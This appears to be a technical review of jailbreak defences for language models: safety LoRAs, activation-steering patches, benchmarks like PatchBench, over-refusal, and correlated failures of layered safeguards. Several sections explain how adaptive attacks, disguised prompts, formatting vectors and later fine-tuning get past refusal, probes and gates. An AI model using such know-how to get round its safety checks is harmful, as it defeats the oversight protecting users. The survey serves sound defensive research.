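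Lowet and Kurzeja provide indirect evidence about the order of training and patching. They trained their activation edits and LoRAs on base models where available, then applied them to the instruction-tuned versions without further training. The defences still worked, and training them directly on the instruction-tuned models was not consistently better. A patch can therefore still work after the extensive training that turns a base model into a chat model, at least when it encodes general good conduct rather than a fix for one jailbreak.

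The choice of baselines also limits how well these studies test Hill's proposal. Zhao and colleagues compared AdaSteer only with defences that need no training. Sheng and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with circuit breakers, but the other baselines they list are steering methods. Comparing steering methods with each other doesn't test whether a patch works better than another round of LoRA on the same jailbreaks.

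## Whether patches fix the failure without blocking harmless requests

A patch can lower the attack success rate (ASR) by repairing a failure or by making the model refuse anything similar. Developers need tests close to the failure to tell which happened, but few researchers run them. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes three things that steering should leave intact: general abilities, behavior closely related to the target, and that related behavior under attack. Of the 12 earlier steering papers it reviewed, eight tested general abilities, two tested related behavior (one of them only partly), and none tested related behavior under attack. The original ReFT paper tested none of the three.

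Goyal and Daumé then steered models to reduce over-refusal, using five methods that included a rank-1 form of ReFT. The models kept their general abilities and still refused plain harmful requests, but became much more vulnerable to jailbreaks. A patch meant to reduce the over-refusal caused by a safety LoRA could therefore undo the LoRA's protection against jailbreaks, and a test on plain harmful requests would not reveal it.

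### Collecting failures to repair

*PatchBench* tests patches on prompts that the model in question has actually answered harmfully, since a prompt that it already refuses leaves nothing to repair. The developers collected these failures in five steps:

1. They took 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets. They removed duplicates, malformed items and prompts whose harmful intent was weak or vague, which left 15,314.
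2. They put every prompt to eight open chat models from four companies, which gave 122,512 answers.
3. WildGuard, a model trained to classify harmful requests and refusals, picked out 6,380 answers that were unsafe and did what the prompt asked.
4. For each model, another language model repeatedly compared two of these failures and chose the more harmful. The developers turned the results into a ranking with the Elo system used in chess.
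5. People read the top 200 failures for each model and kept 50, for a total of 400.

The failures vary between models. Cybersecurity prompts make up 58% of the set for Llama-3.1-8B, while weapons prompts make up 54% of the set for Gemma-3-12B. The two examples in the paper are undisguised harmful questions, so at least part of the benchmark tests for gaps in refusal rather than resistance to attack techniques.

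### Testing the prompts around a failure

For each failure, a language model writes 29 related prompts. Nineteen keep the harmful request but change its form: ten paraphrase it, two translate it, three change the punctuation, three add spelling or grammar mistakes, and one inverts the letter case.

The other ten prompts are harmless. Five keep the structure of the original prompt but ask for something innocent, and five reuse its main harmful words in an innocent question. If the original asked for step-by-step instructions for making a weapon, one of the first five might ask for step-by-step instructions for baking bread, and one of the second five might ask which treaty bans the weapon.

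The benchmark gives each patch two scores:

- Harmful-neighbour correction is the percentage of harmful prompts that the patched model refuses, counting the original and its 19 variants.
- Benign-neighbour preservation is the percentage of the ten harmless prompts that it does not refuse.

A model that refuses 18 of the 20 harmful prompts and 3 of the 10 harmless ones scores 90 for correction and 70 for preservation. A model that refuses everything would score 100 and 0. With 50 failures per model, each model's scores are based on 1,000 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones.

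The developers tested four steering methods. Plain steering adds a refusal vector on every prompt, CAST adds the same vector only when a condition is met, and AdaSteer and AlphaSteer adjust the steering strength according to the activation. The table also gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| Model | Measure | No patch | Plain steering | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
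| Qwen2.5-3B | Correction | 40.1 | 95.6 | 82.5 | 87.9 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Preservation | 98.6 | 66.8 | 82.4 | 84.4 | 94.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 66.49 | 45.68 | 63.05 | 63.99 | 61.61 |
| Mistral-7B | Correction | 32.2 | 89.9 | 67.5 | 77.2 | 73.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Preservation | 99.2 | 63.2 | 91.4 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 62.00 | 40.38 | 60.84 | 50.15 | 51.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Correction | 31.2 | 88.4 | 81.5 | 88.5 | 87.7 |
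| Llama-3.1-8B | Preservation | 97.1 | 47.8 | 70.8 | 65.3 | 73.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 68.28 | 62.09 | 68.21 | 62.47 | 65.78 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Correction | 18.2 | 87.1 | 58.5 | 87.6 | 65.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Preservation | 98.8 | 28.4 | 76.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | MMLU | 58.40 | 41.20 | 57.88 | 54.40 | 48.21 |

Even without a patch, the models refused 18% to 40% of the harmful prompts, because slight rewording sometimes made them refuse. The effect of a patch is the increase over that rate.

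Plain steering corrected most failures by making the model refuse broadly. On Gemma, it raised the correction score from 18.2 to 87.1 but cut the preservation score from 98.8 to 28.4, so the model refused more than seven in ten harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. AdaSteer reached the same correction score on Gemma but kept the preservation score at 86.7.

AlphaSteer achieved the best result on Qwen, raising correction from 40.1 to 92.5 while lowering preservation by only 4.4 points, or 22 of 500 prompts. A selective repair is therefore possible, but no method achieved one on Llama, where even the most selective patch made the model refuse more than a quarter of the harmless neighbours.

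Comparing CAST with plain steering shows roughly what the gate contributes. A perfect gate would keep all of plain steering's gain in correction and none of its loss in preservation. CAST's gate kept 88% of the gain and 53% of the loss on Llama, and 58% of the gain and 31% of the loss on Gemma. The gate does much worse on harmless prompts that share words or structure with a real failure than on the everyday instructions that Lee and colleagues used.

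### Blocking by wording and by structure

A patch can wrongly refuse harmless prompts because of their wording or because of their structure. Plain steering did both, most severely on Gemma and Llama. CAST's wrongful refusals were mainly due to structure on Llama and wording on Gemma, so the type of error depends on the model as well as the method.

With AlphaSteer, Llama refused few additional harmless prompts that reused harmful words, but many that shared the structure of harmful prompts. Its preservation score fell by 23.3 points overall. Each type makes up half of the harmless prompts, so if the whole drop came from the structurally similar ones, the refusal rate on those would have risen by about 47 percentage points.

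The harmless prompts used to build AlphaSteer's patch may explain this. They came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and COCONOT, a set made for studying when models should refuse. Neither set was written to match the structure of the failures, some of which include a list of multiple-choice answers. The patch could therefore have steered a harmless question in an unusual format as if it were harmful.

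Adding harmless structural neighbours to the data used to build the patch might reduce over-refusal. Xue and colleagues reduced it in a similar way when training a model's weights. *PatchBench* used neighbours to choose each method's settings but did not test adding them to the data used to build patches.

### Why exam scores miss the damage

On Llama, CAST lowered MMLU by only 0.07 points but lowered preservation by 26.3 points. On Gemma, it lowered them by 0.52 and 22.0 points. A developer who checked only MMLU would have concluded that the patch had almost no side effects.

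The patch lowers MMLU scores only slightly because of the gate. If the gate stays closed on MMLU questions, the model answers them exactly as it did before, so the test measures the unpatched model. Better gates make this problem worse, because a gate that never opens on MMLU questions leaves the score unchanged, even if the patch works badly on prompts similar to the jailbreaks.

A patch can also make a model's answers worse without making it refuse many more harmless prompts. AlphaSteer lowered MMLU scores by about 10 points on both Mistral and Gemma, although preservation fell by 4 points or less. Preservation counts any answer that isn't a refusal, so a wrong or garbled answer to a harmless prompt still counts as preserved. A developer needs to measure both MMLU and preservation, and preferably also check that the model still gives good answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful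 ones.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found the same gap with vectors that developers add during fine-tuning to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait. MMLU and coherence scores hardly changed, but a vector for hallucination lowered the ASR on HarmBench by 39 to 85 points on three models. The change favoured safety, but it was unintended and did not show up in the MMLU scores.

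Comparing steering vectors doesn't predict such effects well either. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others on three models. The similarity of two steering directions explained at most 23% of the effects. Sometimes steering behaviour A increased B, while steering B reduced A. The paper presents a method for forecasting side effects before steering, which could help a developer decide what to test.

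### How far to trust the scores

WildGuard classified each answer as a refusal or not. Three people also labelled 202 of these answers, and WildGuard's labels matched their majority label on 92.6%. It missed 11 of the 78 refusals and wrongly labelled 4 of the other 124 answers as refusals. Correcting CAST's preservation score on Llama for these error rates would lower it only from 70.8 to about 69, so classification errors can't explain the large losses.

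Smaller differences are less reliable. If the 500 harmless prompts were independent, a score of 70 would have a standard error of about 2 points, but the real uncertainty is larger because each group of ten comes from one failure. Scores also depend on which language model writes the neighbours. Replacing Mistral Large with GPT-4o lowered CAST's preservation score by about 10 points on both Llama and Gemma, although the order of the methods, averaged over the four models, stayed the same.

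That order did not hold on Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model with 109 billion parameters.

| Llama-4-Scout | No patch | Plain steering | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 18.0 | 62.5 | 44.6 | 73.6 | 79.7 |
| Preservation | 98.6 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 84.2 | 74.8 |

Here plain steering was among the methods that disrupted harmless requests least, and AlphaSteer disrupted them most. The strength of the steering may matter as much as the method. On the smaller models, the developers set plain steering's strength to get as many refusals as possible without badly degrading the answers, and weaker steering might have disrupted fewer harmless requests. To compare methods fairly, a developer would tune each one to the same correction score and then compare preservation.

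The benchmark also differs from Hill's proposal in using one patch per model, built from about 1,500 harmful prompts, instead of a separate patch for each failure. The developers scored each neighbourhood separately and averaged the results, so the scores can't show whether repairing one failure disturbs the repair of another. A patch made for a single failure might be more selective, or might miss more paraphrases.

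Second, they added no safety LoRA before the patch. A LoRA would probably remove many of the 50 failures and might already make the model refuse some harmless neighbours. A fair test of the patch as a second stage would collect the failures that remain after the LoRA and measure preservation before and after the patch.

### Steering without a refusal direction

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, report much less over-refusal with a method that doesn't push towards refusal at all. It monitors how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. If a token gives K earlier tokens the attention weights p₁ to p_K, which add up to 1, the spread is:

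H = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln K

H is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 1 when it is even. TERM compares H for the latest tokens with its value at the end of the prompt. If attention becomes more diffuse as the model writes its answer, a running signal C rises from 0 towards 1. TERM then rescales what one layer adds to the activation:

h′ = h_in + ω(h_out − h_in), where ω = max(−1, 1 − βC)

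h_in and h_out are the activations entering and leaving the layer. With β = 9, the value for Llama, the layer adds nothing when C is about 0.11. When C reaches 0.22, the layer subtracts what it would normally add.

Without the comparison with the prompt, over-refusal on Llama rose from 1.43% to 77.83%. It is less clear why reversing a layer's contribution both stops jailbreaks and reduces over-refusal. Dang and colleagues found that the reversal moved activations towards refusal on jailbreaks and away from refusal on XSTest prompts, but this doesn't explain why it does so.

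The table compares TERM with AlphaSteer on six types of attack and XSTest's 250 safe prompts. The counts and the ASRs without a patch are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | ASR, no patch | ASR, AlphaSteer | ASR, TERM | Safe prompts refused, no patch | Refused, AlphaSteer | Refused, TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2% | 8.2% | 3.0% | 18 | 22 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 10 | 11 | 3 |
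| Gemma-2-9B | 64.8% | 0.7% | 10.8% | 42 | 52 | 13 |

TERM made all three models refuse fewer safe prompts than they did without a patch. On Gemma, however, it let through about 16 times as many attacks as AlphaSteer, so the better choice there depends on how a developer weighs missed attacks against refused safe prompts. The settings used for TERM gave the lowest over-refusal in several tuning experiments on XSTest itself, which suggests that TERM would refuse somewhat more safe prompts on new data.

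XSTest is also a weak guide to how a patch affects harmless prompts close to the failure it repairs. In the main comparison by Dang and colleagues, Llama with AdaSteer refused only 1.6% of XSTest's safe prompts. In *PatchBench*, the same combination refused 34.7% of harmless neighbours. The two teams built and tuned AdaSteer on different data, so the difference in prompts may not explain the whole gap. Even so, TERM's low over-refusal on XSTest doesn't establish that it would avoid blocking harmless neighbours, and nobody has tested it on them.

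Averages can also hide new failures caused by a patch, even when the ASR falls. On Qwen3-14B, TERM blocked 103 of 650 attacks that had previously succeeded, but 56 that the model had previously blocked now succeeded. Among 550 harmless prompts, it removed 9 refusals and added 33. Developers should therefore compare a model's answers to each prompt before and after patching.

In tests of general ability, TERM lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 0.14 points on MMLU but by 3.79 on grade-school maths (GSM8K). *ALTSTEER* (2026) also found that earlier steering methods damaged mathematical reasoning especially severely.

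### What steering costs agents

Agents (models that use tools such as email and web search) raise a similar problem. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email that the agent will read. The user's request is harmless and the task usually requires the retrieved text, so a defence has to stop the agent from following instructions in the text while still letting it use the information there.

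*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) builds a steering vector from pairs of episodes that differ in whether the model followed an embedded instruction. It subtracts this vector from the activation of every token in a tool's output, but not from the activations of tokens in the user's message or the model's answer. It doesn't check for an attack first, so it also applies the subtraction to harmless tool outputs.

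On AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, attackers achieved their goal in 10.0% to 48.9% of cases on five undefended models, and in 0.6% to 7.9% when the models used the CounterSteer defence. When there was no attack, agents with CounterSteer completed 93% to 100% as many tasks as they did without it. PIGuard, a filter that deletes suspicious text, stopped more attacks on gpt-oss-20b than CounterSteer did, but the agent completed only 58% as many tasks as it did with no defence.

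Ordinary exams can't measure how much CounterSteer reduces performance, because they contain no tool outputs and the model therefore runs unmodified. Russinovich therefore also placed the exam questions inside simulated tool outputs. The table gives the results for gpt-oss-20b.

| Test | Ordinary question, steering on or off | In tool output, steering off | In tool output, steering on |
|---|---|---|---|
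| GSM8K | 89.6% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| MMLU | 81.4% | 81.0% | 70.2% |
| IFEval | 62.4% | 67.2% | 52.0% |

The vector did not affect grade-school maths but lowered MMLU by 10.8 points and IFEval, the instruction-following test, by 15.2. Some loss on IFEval is expected because the defence is meant to weaken instructions in tool outputs. The MMLU loss is a side effect, and it appeared only when the correct option was not listed first. Sometimes the model compared the later options poorly, and sometimes it kept quoting the question until it ran out of space. On Qwen, TERM lowered maths scores more than MMLU scores, so neither test can replace the other.

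Steering also made summaries worse. A language-model judge rated summaries and other text written from steered tool outputs as equivalent to the originals 7 to 9 points less often than second versions written by the unmodified model.

Much of the loss in completed tasks may come from the size of the push, whatever its direction. In an earlier run, CounterSteer's vector reduced completed tasks by 14.5 points, while two random vectors of the same size reduced them by 21.8 and 27.3. The differences were not statistically significant, but they give no sign that a more precise direction would have preserved more tasks. Russinovich concluded that strength was the useful setting to control. A developer patching a jailbreak could likewise start by finding the weakest push that still stops the attack, then test similar harmless requests at that strength.

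## How the combined defence fails

Hill's proposal relies on the patch to catch jailbreaks that the LoRA misses, so the patch adds little if both miss the same ones. Attackers can also look for prompts that get past both, and later changes to the model can weaken defences that worked when the developer tested them.

### Shared causes

Safety engineers call the use of several protections defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that the aim is to stay safe even if some of them fail. The approach doesn't work if one cause makes them all fail.

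Suppose a safety LoRA misses 10% of attacks and a patch misses 20%. If the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of attacks get past both. If the patch misses every attack that the LoRA misses, 10% get past both and the patch adds nothing. In general, for miss rates a and b:

share that gets past both = ab + φ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

φ is the correlation between the two defences' misses. If their miss rates are 10% and 20%, the share of jailbreaks that both miss is 2% + 12% × φ. This share reaches 10% when φ is 0.67, the highest value possible for these two rates.

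A jailbreak that hides the harm in a request could defeat the LoRA, the gate and the refusal vector together. The LoRA's training teaches the model to refuse when its activations indicate harm, and the gate reads activations from the same model, so a disguise that moves the activations far enough from those of refused requests could both prevent the LoRA from producing a refusal and keep the gate closed. The same shift could leave the vector too weak, since Zhao and colleagues found with AdaSteer that jailbreaks further from the refused requests need a stronger push. A vector without a gate depends least on recognising harm, because it pushes every prompt, but it also causes the most over-refusal.

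*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven layers of jailbreak defence, including a linear probe that reads middle-layer activations. In 93% of random pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, the probe gave the harmful one the higher score. But it blocked none of the attacked prompts, because the attack moved their scores into the range of harmless prompts. A gate that reads similar activations could fail to recognise attacked prompts for the same reason.

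#### How often layers fail together

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often checks on AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database, fail on the same cases. The checks were a list of 174 text-matching rules and several language models acting as judges. Of 1,119 test actions, 560 should have been blocked. The table counts an action as caught if the check refers it to a human.

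| Pair of checks | Miss rates alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Observed joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges missed nearly five times as many actions together as they would have if their misses were independent, while the misses of the rules and the judge were close to independent. When Yang counted referrals as misses, the median correlation between judges was 0.43. With that correlation, 7.2% of attacks would get through in the example with 10% and 20% miss rates.

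Making one layer more accurate doesn't necessarily improve the whole defence. Extra rules lowered the rule list's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. A cruder list, which missed 85.7% of dangerous actions by itself, caught a few of the actions the judges had missed.

A safety LoRA and an activation patch are probably more like two judges than a judge and a rule list, since both work through the activations of one model. But Yang didn't test jailbreaks or attackers who adapt, so the correlation for a LoRA and a patch could be quite different.

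Layers can also fail together because some attacks are harder for any defence to stop. Suppose half of the attacks are easy, with miss rates of 2% for the LoRA and 4% for the patch, and half are hard, with rates of 18% and 36%. The averages are still 10% and 20%. Even if the misses are independent within each half, 3.3% of attacks get past both layers, instead of the 2% given by multiplying the averages. Yang estimated that differences in difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the correlation between judges, depending on the method. The difficulty measure may be incomplete, so the remaining correlation doesn't prove that the judges share a flaw.

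#### When acting on the same activations helps

A LoRA and a patch can combine their effects on one activation, so together they can stop a jailbreak that neither would stop alone, which two independent filters cannot do. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the model refused at a score of 4.0 and the jailbreak scored 2.0. If the LoRA and the patch each raise the score by 1.2, either one alone brings it only to 3.2, but together they bring it to 4.4 and the model refuses.

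This could explain why steering worked so well after the rank-1 LoRA in Stickland and colleagues' experiment. But a well-disguised jailbreak might score so low that the LoRA and steering together are not enough to stop it.

#### Measuring the overlap

A developer can reduce shared failures by adding a layer that uses different information, such as a separate model that checks the finished answer. Yang's results suggest that another language model won't be fully independent, so the developer still needs to measure how often the layers fail together.

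Attacking each defence separately doesn't measure this. One wording of a request might get past the LoRA and another might get past the patch, while no wording gets past both. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* therefore separates three quantities:

- how often attackers can obtain the same harmful behaviour from each defence separately, possibly with different prompts
- how often the same prompt gets past both defences
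- how often an attacker succeeds against the assembled system.

The separate results don't put a limit on the other two quantities. To test Hill's proposal, a developer should send the same prompts to the model with only the LoRA, only the patch, and both, then attack the complete system.

### Attackers who adapt

*CLEAR* tested its gated safety LoRA on Gemma-2-2B with 100 harmful HarmBench requests and a white-box attack, in which the attacker has access to the model's internals. The attack made small changes to the activations at one of three depths to make a harmful answer more likely.

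For this test, they added a defence that pulls activations towards those of harmless prompts. They found the 128 main directions in which harmless activations vary and, for each activation h, calculated the closest point p that those directions can reach from the harmless average. The defence then replaces h with:

h′ = p + γ(h − p)

At γ = 1 the activation stays the same, and at γ = 0 it becomes p. In the test, γ ranged from 0.80 to 0.05, with lower values for prompts that had unusually high gate scores. The table gives the ASR for each point of attack.

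| Training | Input embeddings | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR with projection | 0.0% | 7.1% | 18.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 47.0% | 35.0% | 22.0% |
| Always-on LoRA | 54.0% | 48.0% | 31.0% |

The full defence did much better than the baselines against attacks on the embeddings and the middle layer. At the final layer, its 3.6-point lead over full fine-tuning is smaller than the difference's standard error of nearly 6 points.

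The developers give no results for CLEAR without the projection, so the gated LoRA may contribute little to the defence. They also did not explicitly design their attack to lower the gate score or avoid the projection. An attacker who did might do better.

Attackers who knew how activation-based defences worked have defeated several of them, including AdaSteer in *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) and JBShield in *Revisiting JBShield* (2026). JBShield's developers had reported an attack success rate of 0% in their own adaptive test. A developer should therefore ask other people to attack the system, in addition to running their own tests.

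Some steering defences resist certain adaptive attacks well. CounterSteer protects agents from instructions hidden in tool outputs, and Russinovich tested it against an attacker that rewrote its text in response to the defended agent. Rewriting raised the attacker's success rate only from 14.7% to 17.5%, compared with gains of about 7 points against each of the two strongest rival defences. But a different search found a weakness shared by every inference-time defence in the comparison, and combining several such defences might not remove it.

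#### Training against disguises

One possible remedy is activation consistency training, the activation-matching method that Irpan and colleagues tested. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on fixed attack templates from 62.6% to 0% for Qwen3-8B and from 73.5% to 11.2% for Gemma-4-E4B. For Qwen3-1.7B, it lowered the ASR from 63.2% to 2.4%, while training on outputs lowered it only to 51.0%.

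Those results don't show how well the method resists an attacker that adapts. To measure that, a developer needs to train a new attacker against each defended model, as in the same paper, and test it on requests left out of its training. An attacker built for the undefended model may fail only because it hasn't adapted to the defence.

### Interference from other steering

A developer may steer a model for reasons unrelated to safety, such as making it produce output in a particular format. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) found that such steering can make jailbreaks more successful, even when the attacker can't see or control it.

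One vector, built from 100 harmless instructions, was meant to make models more willing to comply. Another was meant to make them answer in JSON, and was built from 400 instructions with and without a request for that format. Both worked. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74%.

The same vectors also weakened refusal of plain harmful requests. The compliance vector raised the ASR on Llama-3-8B from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised it on Llama-2-7B from 0% to 11.5%. The table shows how the vectors affected three attacks on Llama-2-7B that revise the request in response to the model's answers.

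| Attack | Requests | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

The increases with CoP are too large to be noise. With PAIR, the JSON vector added only two successes out of 50, which could easily be due to chance.

#### How a formatting vector weakens refusal

Xiong and colleagues compared next-token probabilities with and without steering. The probabilities differed most in the first few tokens of the answer, especially for harmful requests. Refusals usually begin there, and each later token depends on the ones before it. If steering makes an answer begin as JSON instead of an apology, the model is more likely to continue with the requested content.

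The formatting vector can also cancel a patch directly. In the two-dimensional example, the patched jailbreak's score only just reached the refusal threshold of 4.0, so the model answers if the vector lowers that score by 0.5.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of overlap on six chat models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They built steering vectors for traits such as openness and sycophancy by comparing activations on opposite answers to multiple-choice questions. They then sent the steered models 100 harmful requests, both unmodified and with two simple attack templates. Depending on the trait, steering raised the ASR by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50.

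The effect depended strongly on the angle between the vector and the refusal direction. With one attack template, the cosine between them explained 85% to 91% of the variation in the effect on five models, but only 2% on the smallest. On Qwen 14B, each 0.1 decrease in the cosine was associated with an additional increase in ASR of about 18 points per unit of steering strength. A trait's name was a poor guide to its effect. For example, a vector for coordinating with other AI systems sounds dangerous but made jailbreaks less successful.

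Removing the overlap helped less than the correlations suggest. When Li and colleagues subtracted each vector's component along the refusal direction, the average change in attack success rate shrank by only 11% to 25%. Refusal may also depend on other directions, and later layers may recreate the removed component.

#### Removing the damaging component

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learn which direction to remove instead of assuming that it is the refusal direction. Their method is also called CAST, but it is unrelated to conditional activation steering. For a steering vector v and a learned direction r of length 1, the corrected vector is:

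v* = v − (r·v)r

Training optimises r to restore refusals of harmful prompts. It also limits how far the corrected vector's intended effect can differ from the original's, and penalises any increase in refusals of harmless prompts. If the model exceeds either limit, the corresponding term in the loss automatically gets more weight.

The tests covered vectors for three traits: corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the average ASR across the three traits and seven settings (plain requests and six kinds of attack).

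| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The correction also worked on three attacks that weren't used in training. On average, the corrected vectors kept 88% of the intended effect on Qwen2.5-14B and slightly strengthened it on the other two models. Refusals of XSTest's safe prompts were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered rate. Without the limits, one vector raised refusals of harmless prompts by 50 points on Llama.

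Li and Kasneci conclude that the damaging part of a vector is largely separable from the useful part. The results support this, but removing the damaging part can't by itself explain why the Qwen models became safer than they were without steering. On Qwen2.5-7B, the corrected vector made most attacks less successful whether Li and Kasneci added or subtracted it, so it wasn't simply pushing the model towards refusal. Some of the improvement may come from disturbing the activations, since Ball and colleagues stopped many jailbreaks by adding random vectors.

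A simpler remedy is to include harmful requests when building the vector. Xiong and colleagues built a compliance vector from 50 harmless instructions paired with compliance and 50 harmful ones paired with refusal. In their test on Llama-3-8B, the ASR for plain requests was 4% with no steering, 36% with the ordinary compliance vector and 5% with the new one. Under the CoP attack, it was 73% with no steering, 93% with the ordinary vector and 76% with the new one.

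None of these experiments combined a formatting or trait vector with a safety LoRA and a jailbreak patch. A developer who uses all three should run the jailbreak tests with every vector active.

### Later fine-tuning

A customer or developer may fine-tune a safe model for another task, such as answering medical questions. The training loss rewards correct answers but doesn't penalise the model for refusing fewer harmful requests. An update that improves performance on the task can therefore weaken refusal, or rotate the refusal direction away from the one an existing patch uses.

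Asif and Amiri tracked Llama-3.1-8B's activations on harmful prompts during training with ReFT. They represented refusal as a small set of directions, which together form the refusal subspace. Over 1,000 steps, the activations' component in that subspace shrank by 32%, and the subspace rotated. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 7% to 41%.

The share of the training update's length that lay in the refusal subspace rose from 12% to 46%. This subspace appears to have had four dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random update would have only about 3% of its length in a subspace of that size. Training was therefore changing refusal much more than an unrelated update would.

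#### RefusalGuard

Their remedy, RefusalGuard, is a form of ReFT that discourages edits in the refusal subspace. If P is the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector inside that subspace, the loss is:

loss = task loss + λ · average of |P(h′ − h)|²

The edit can still change the activation freely in other directions. A larger λ protects refusal more but restricts learning. In the Llama experiment, the ASR and utility score were 41% and 0.781 at λ = 0, 12% and 0.772 at λ = 0.1, and 7% and 0.749 at λ = 0.5.

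The next table compares ordinary LoRA with RefusalGuard after training Llama-3.1-8B on harmless data. The ASR ranges cover three sets of harmful prompts.

| Training task | ASR, LoRA | ASR, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 34.0–39.0% | 3.5–5.0% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 33.0–38.0% | 4.0–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| OpenOrca (general instructions) | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

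RefusalGuard kept most refusals but lowered accuracy by about two points. Because LoRA changes weights and RefusalGuard edits activations, this table doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The experiment that varies λ does isolate it, and also shows a large benefit.

In their stress test with 10 harmful training examples, Asif and Amiri also included circuit breakers and RepBend.

| Method, on Llama-3.1-8B | ASR on three harmful test sets | GSM8K accuracy |
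|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 69.0–75.0% | 76.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 21.5–27.0% | 73.0% |
| RepBend | 10.5–14.5% | 70.5% |
| RefusalGuard | 0.9–2.0% | 67.0% |

RefusalGuard had the lowest ASR, but also the lowest maths score, nine points below LoRA's. The comparison favours RefusalGuard because circuit breakers and RepBend were designed to make models resist jailbreaks, not to preserve refusal through later training. Oddly, RefusalGuard's ASR was lower after harmful training than after harmless training, which the paper doesn't explain.

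In Hill's design, RefusalGuard would suit later edits unrelated to safety. A developer would first train the safety LoRA, then find the refusal subspace in the finished model and protect it with a penalty. That penalty would hinder a jailbreak patch, which may need to push activations towards refusal.

#### Deliberate removal

RefusalGuard works only if the person doing the training chooses to use it. Anyone who runs their own copy of the model can leave out the activation patch, because it is an extra step in the computation, and can also leave out a LoRA that the developer stores separately. Merging the LoRA into the weights prevents them from leaving it out, but further training can still undo its effect, as the stress test shows for Llama's existing safety training. The two-stage defence is therefore much easier to maintain when the developer hosts the model and controls any fine-tuning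 than when users can download the weights.

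## Whether the parts are modular and inspectable

Hill hoped the two-stage approach would be modular and interpretable, and a developer can test for both. A part is modular if the developer can remove, replace or add it without changing what the other parts do. It is inspectable if a person can examine it and predict which prompts it will affect, and how.

To test ten patches for modularity, a developer keeps a separate set of attacks for each patch, plus a set of harmless prompts. They run every set with all ten patches on, then rerun every set with one patch off at a time. If the patches are modular, switching one off raises the attack success rate (ASR) only on that patch's set. This takes 11 rounds of testing, while testing every combination of patches would take 1,024, but it can miss effects that appear only when several patches are off.

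Stickland and colleagues' results suggest that Hill's two stages would fail the replacement part of this test. The same steering vector, at the same strength, lowered the attack success rate much more after one safety LoRA than after another.

### What merging loses

Once a developer merges a LoRA, the merged matrix doesn't show which part of each weight came from the LoRA. The developer needs a copy of the original weights or of B and A to undo the merge, gate the LoRA or adjust its strength.

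Merging can also change what the LoRA does because of rounding. Many models store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If a LoRA adds 0.00005 to a weight of that size, the merged weight rounds back to its old value. An unmerged LoRA avoids this because the model computes its contribution separately.

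*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compares the answers of 51 trained LoRAs before and after merging into bf16 weights, on 3,406 prompts. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a merged version only if at least 99% of its answers agreed with the unmerged version's and its three main scores moved by at most two points. Only 3 of the 51 passed. Most of the score differences were small, but merging weakened one training method whose updates were small and spread over many weights. A developer who plans to merge a safety LoRA should therefore build and test the patches on the merged model.

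Unmerged LoRAs are easier to manage. Hugging Face's guide *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* explains how to attach several named adapters to one model, switch between them, disable them all or delete one. Disabling a LoRA restores the original model exactly.

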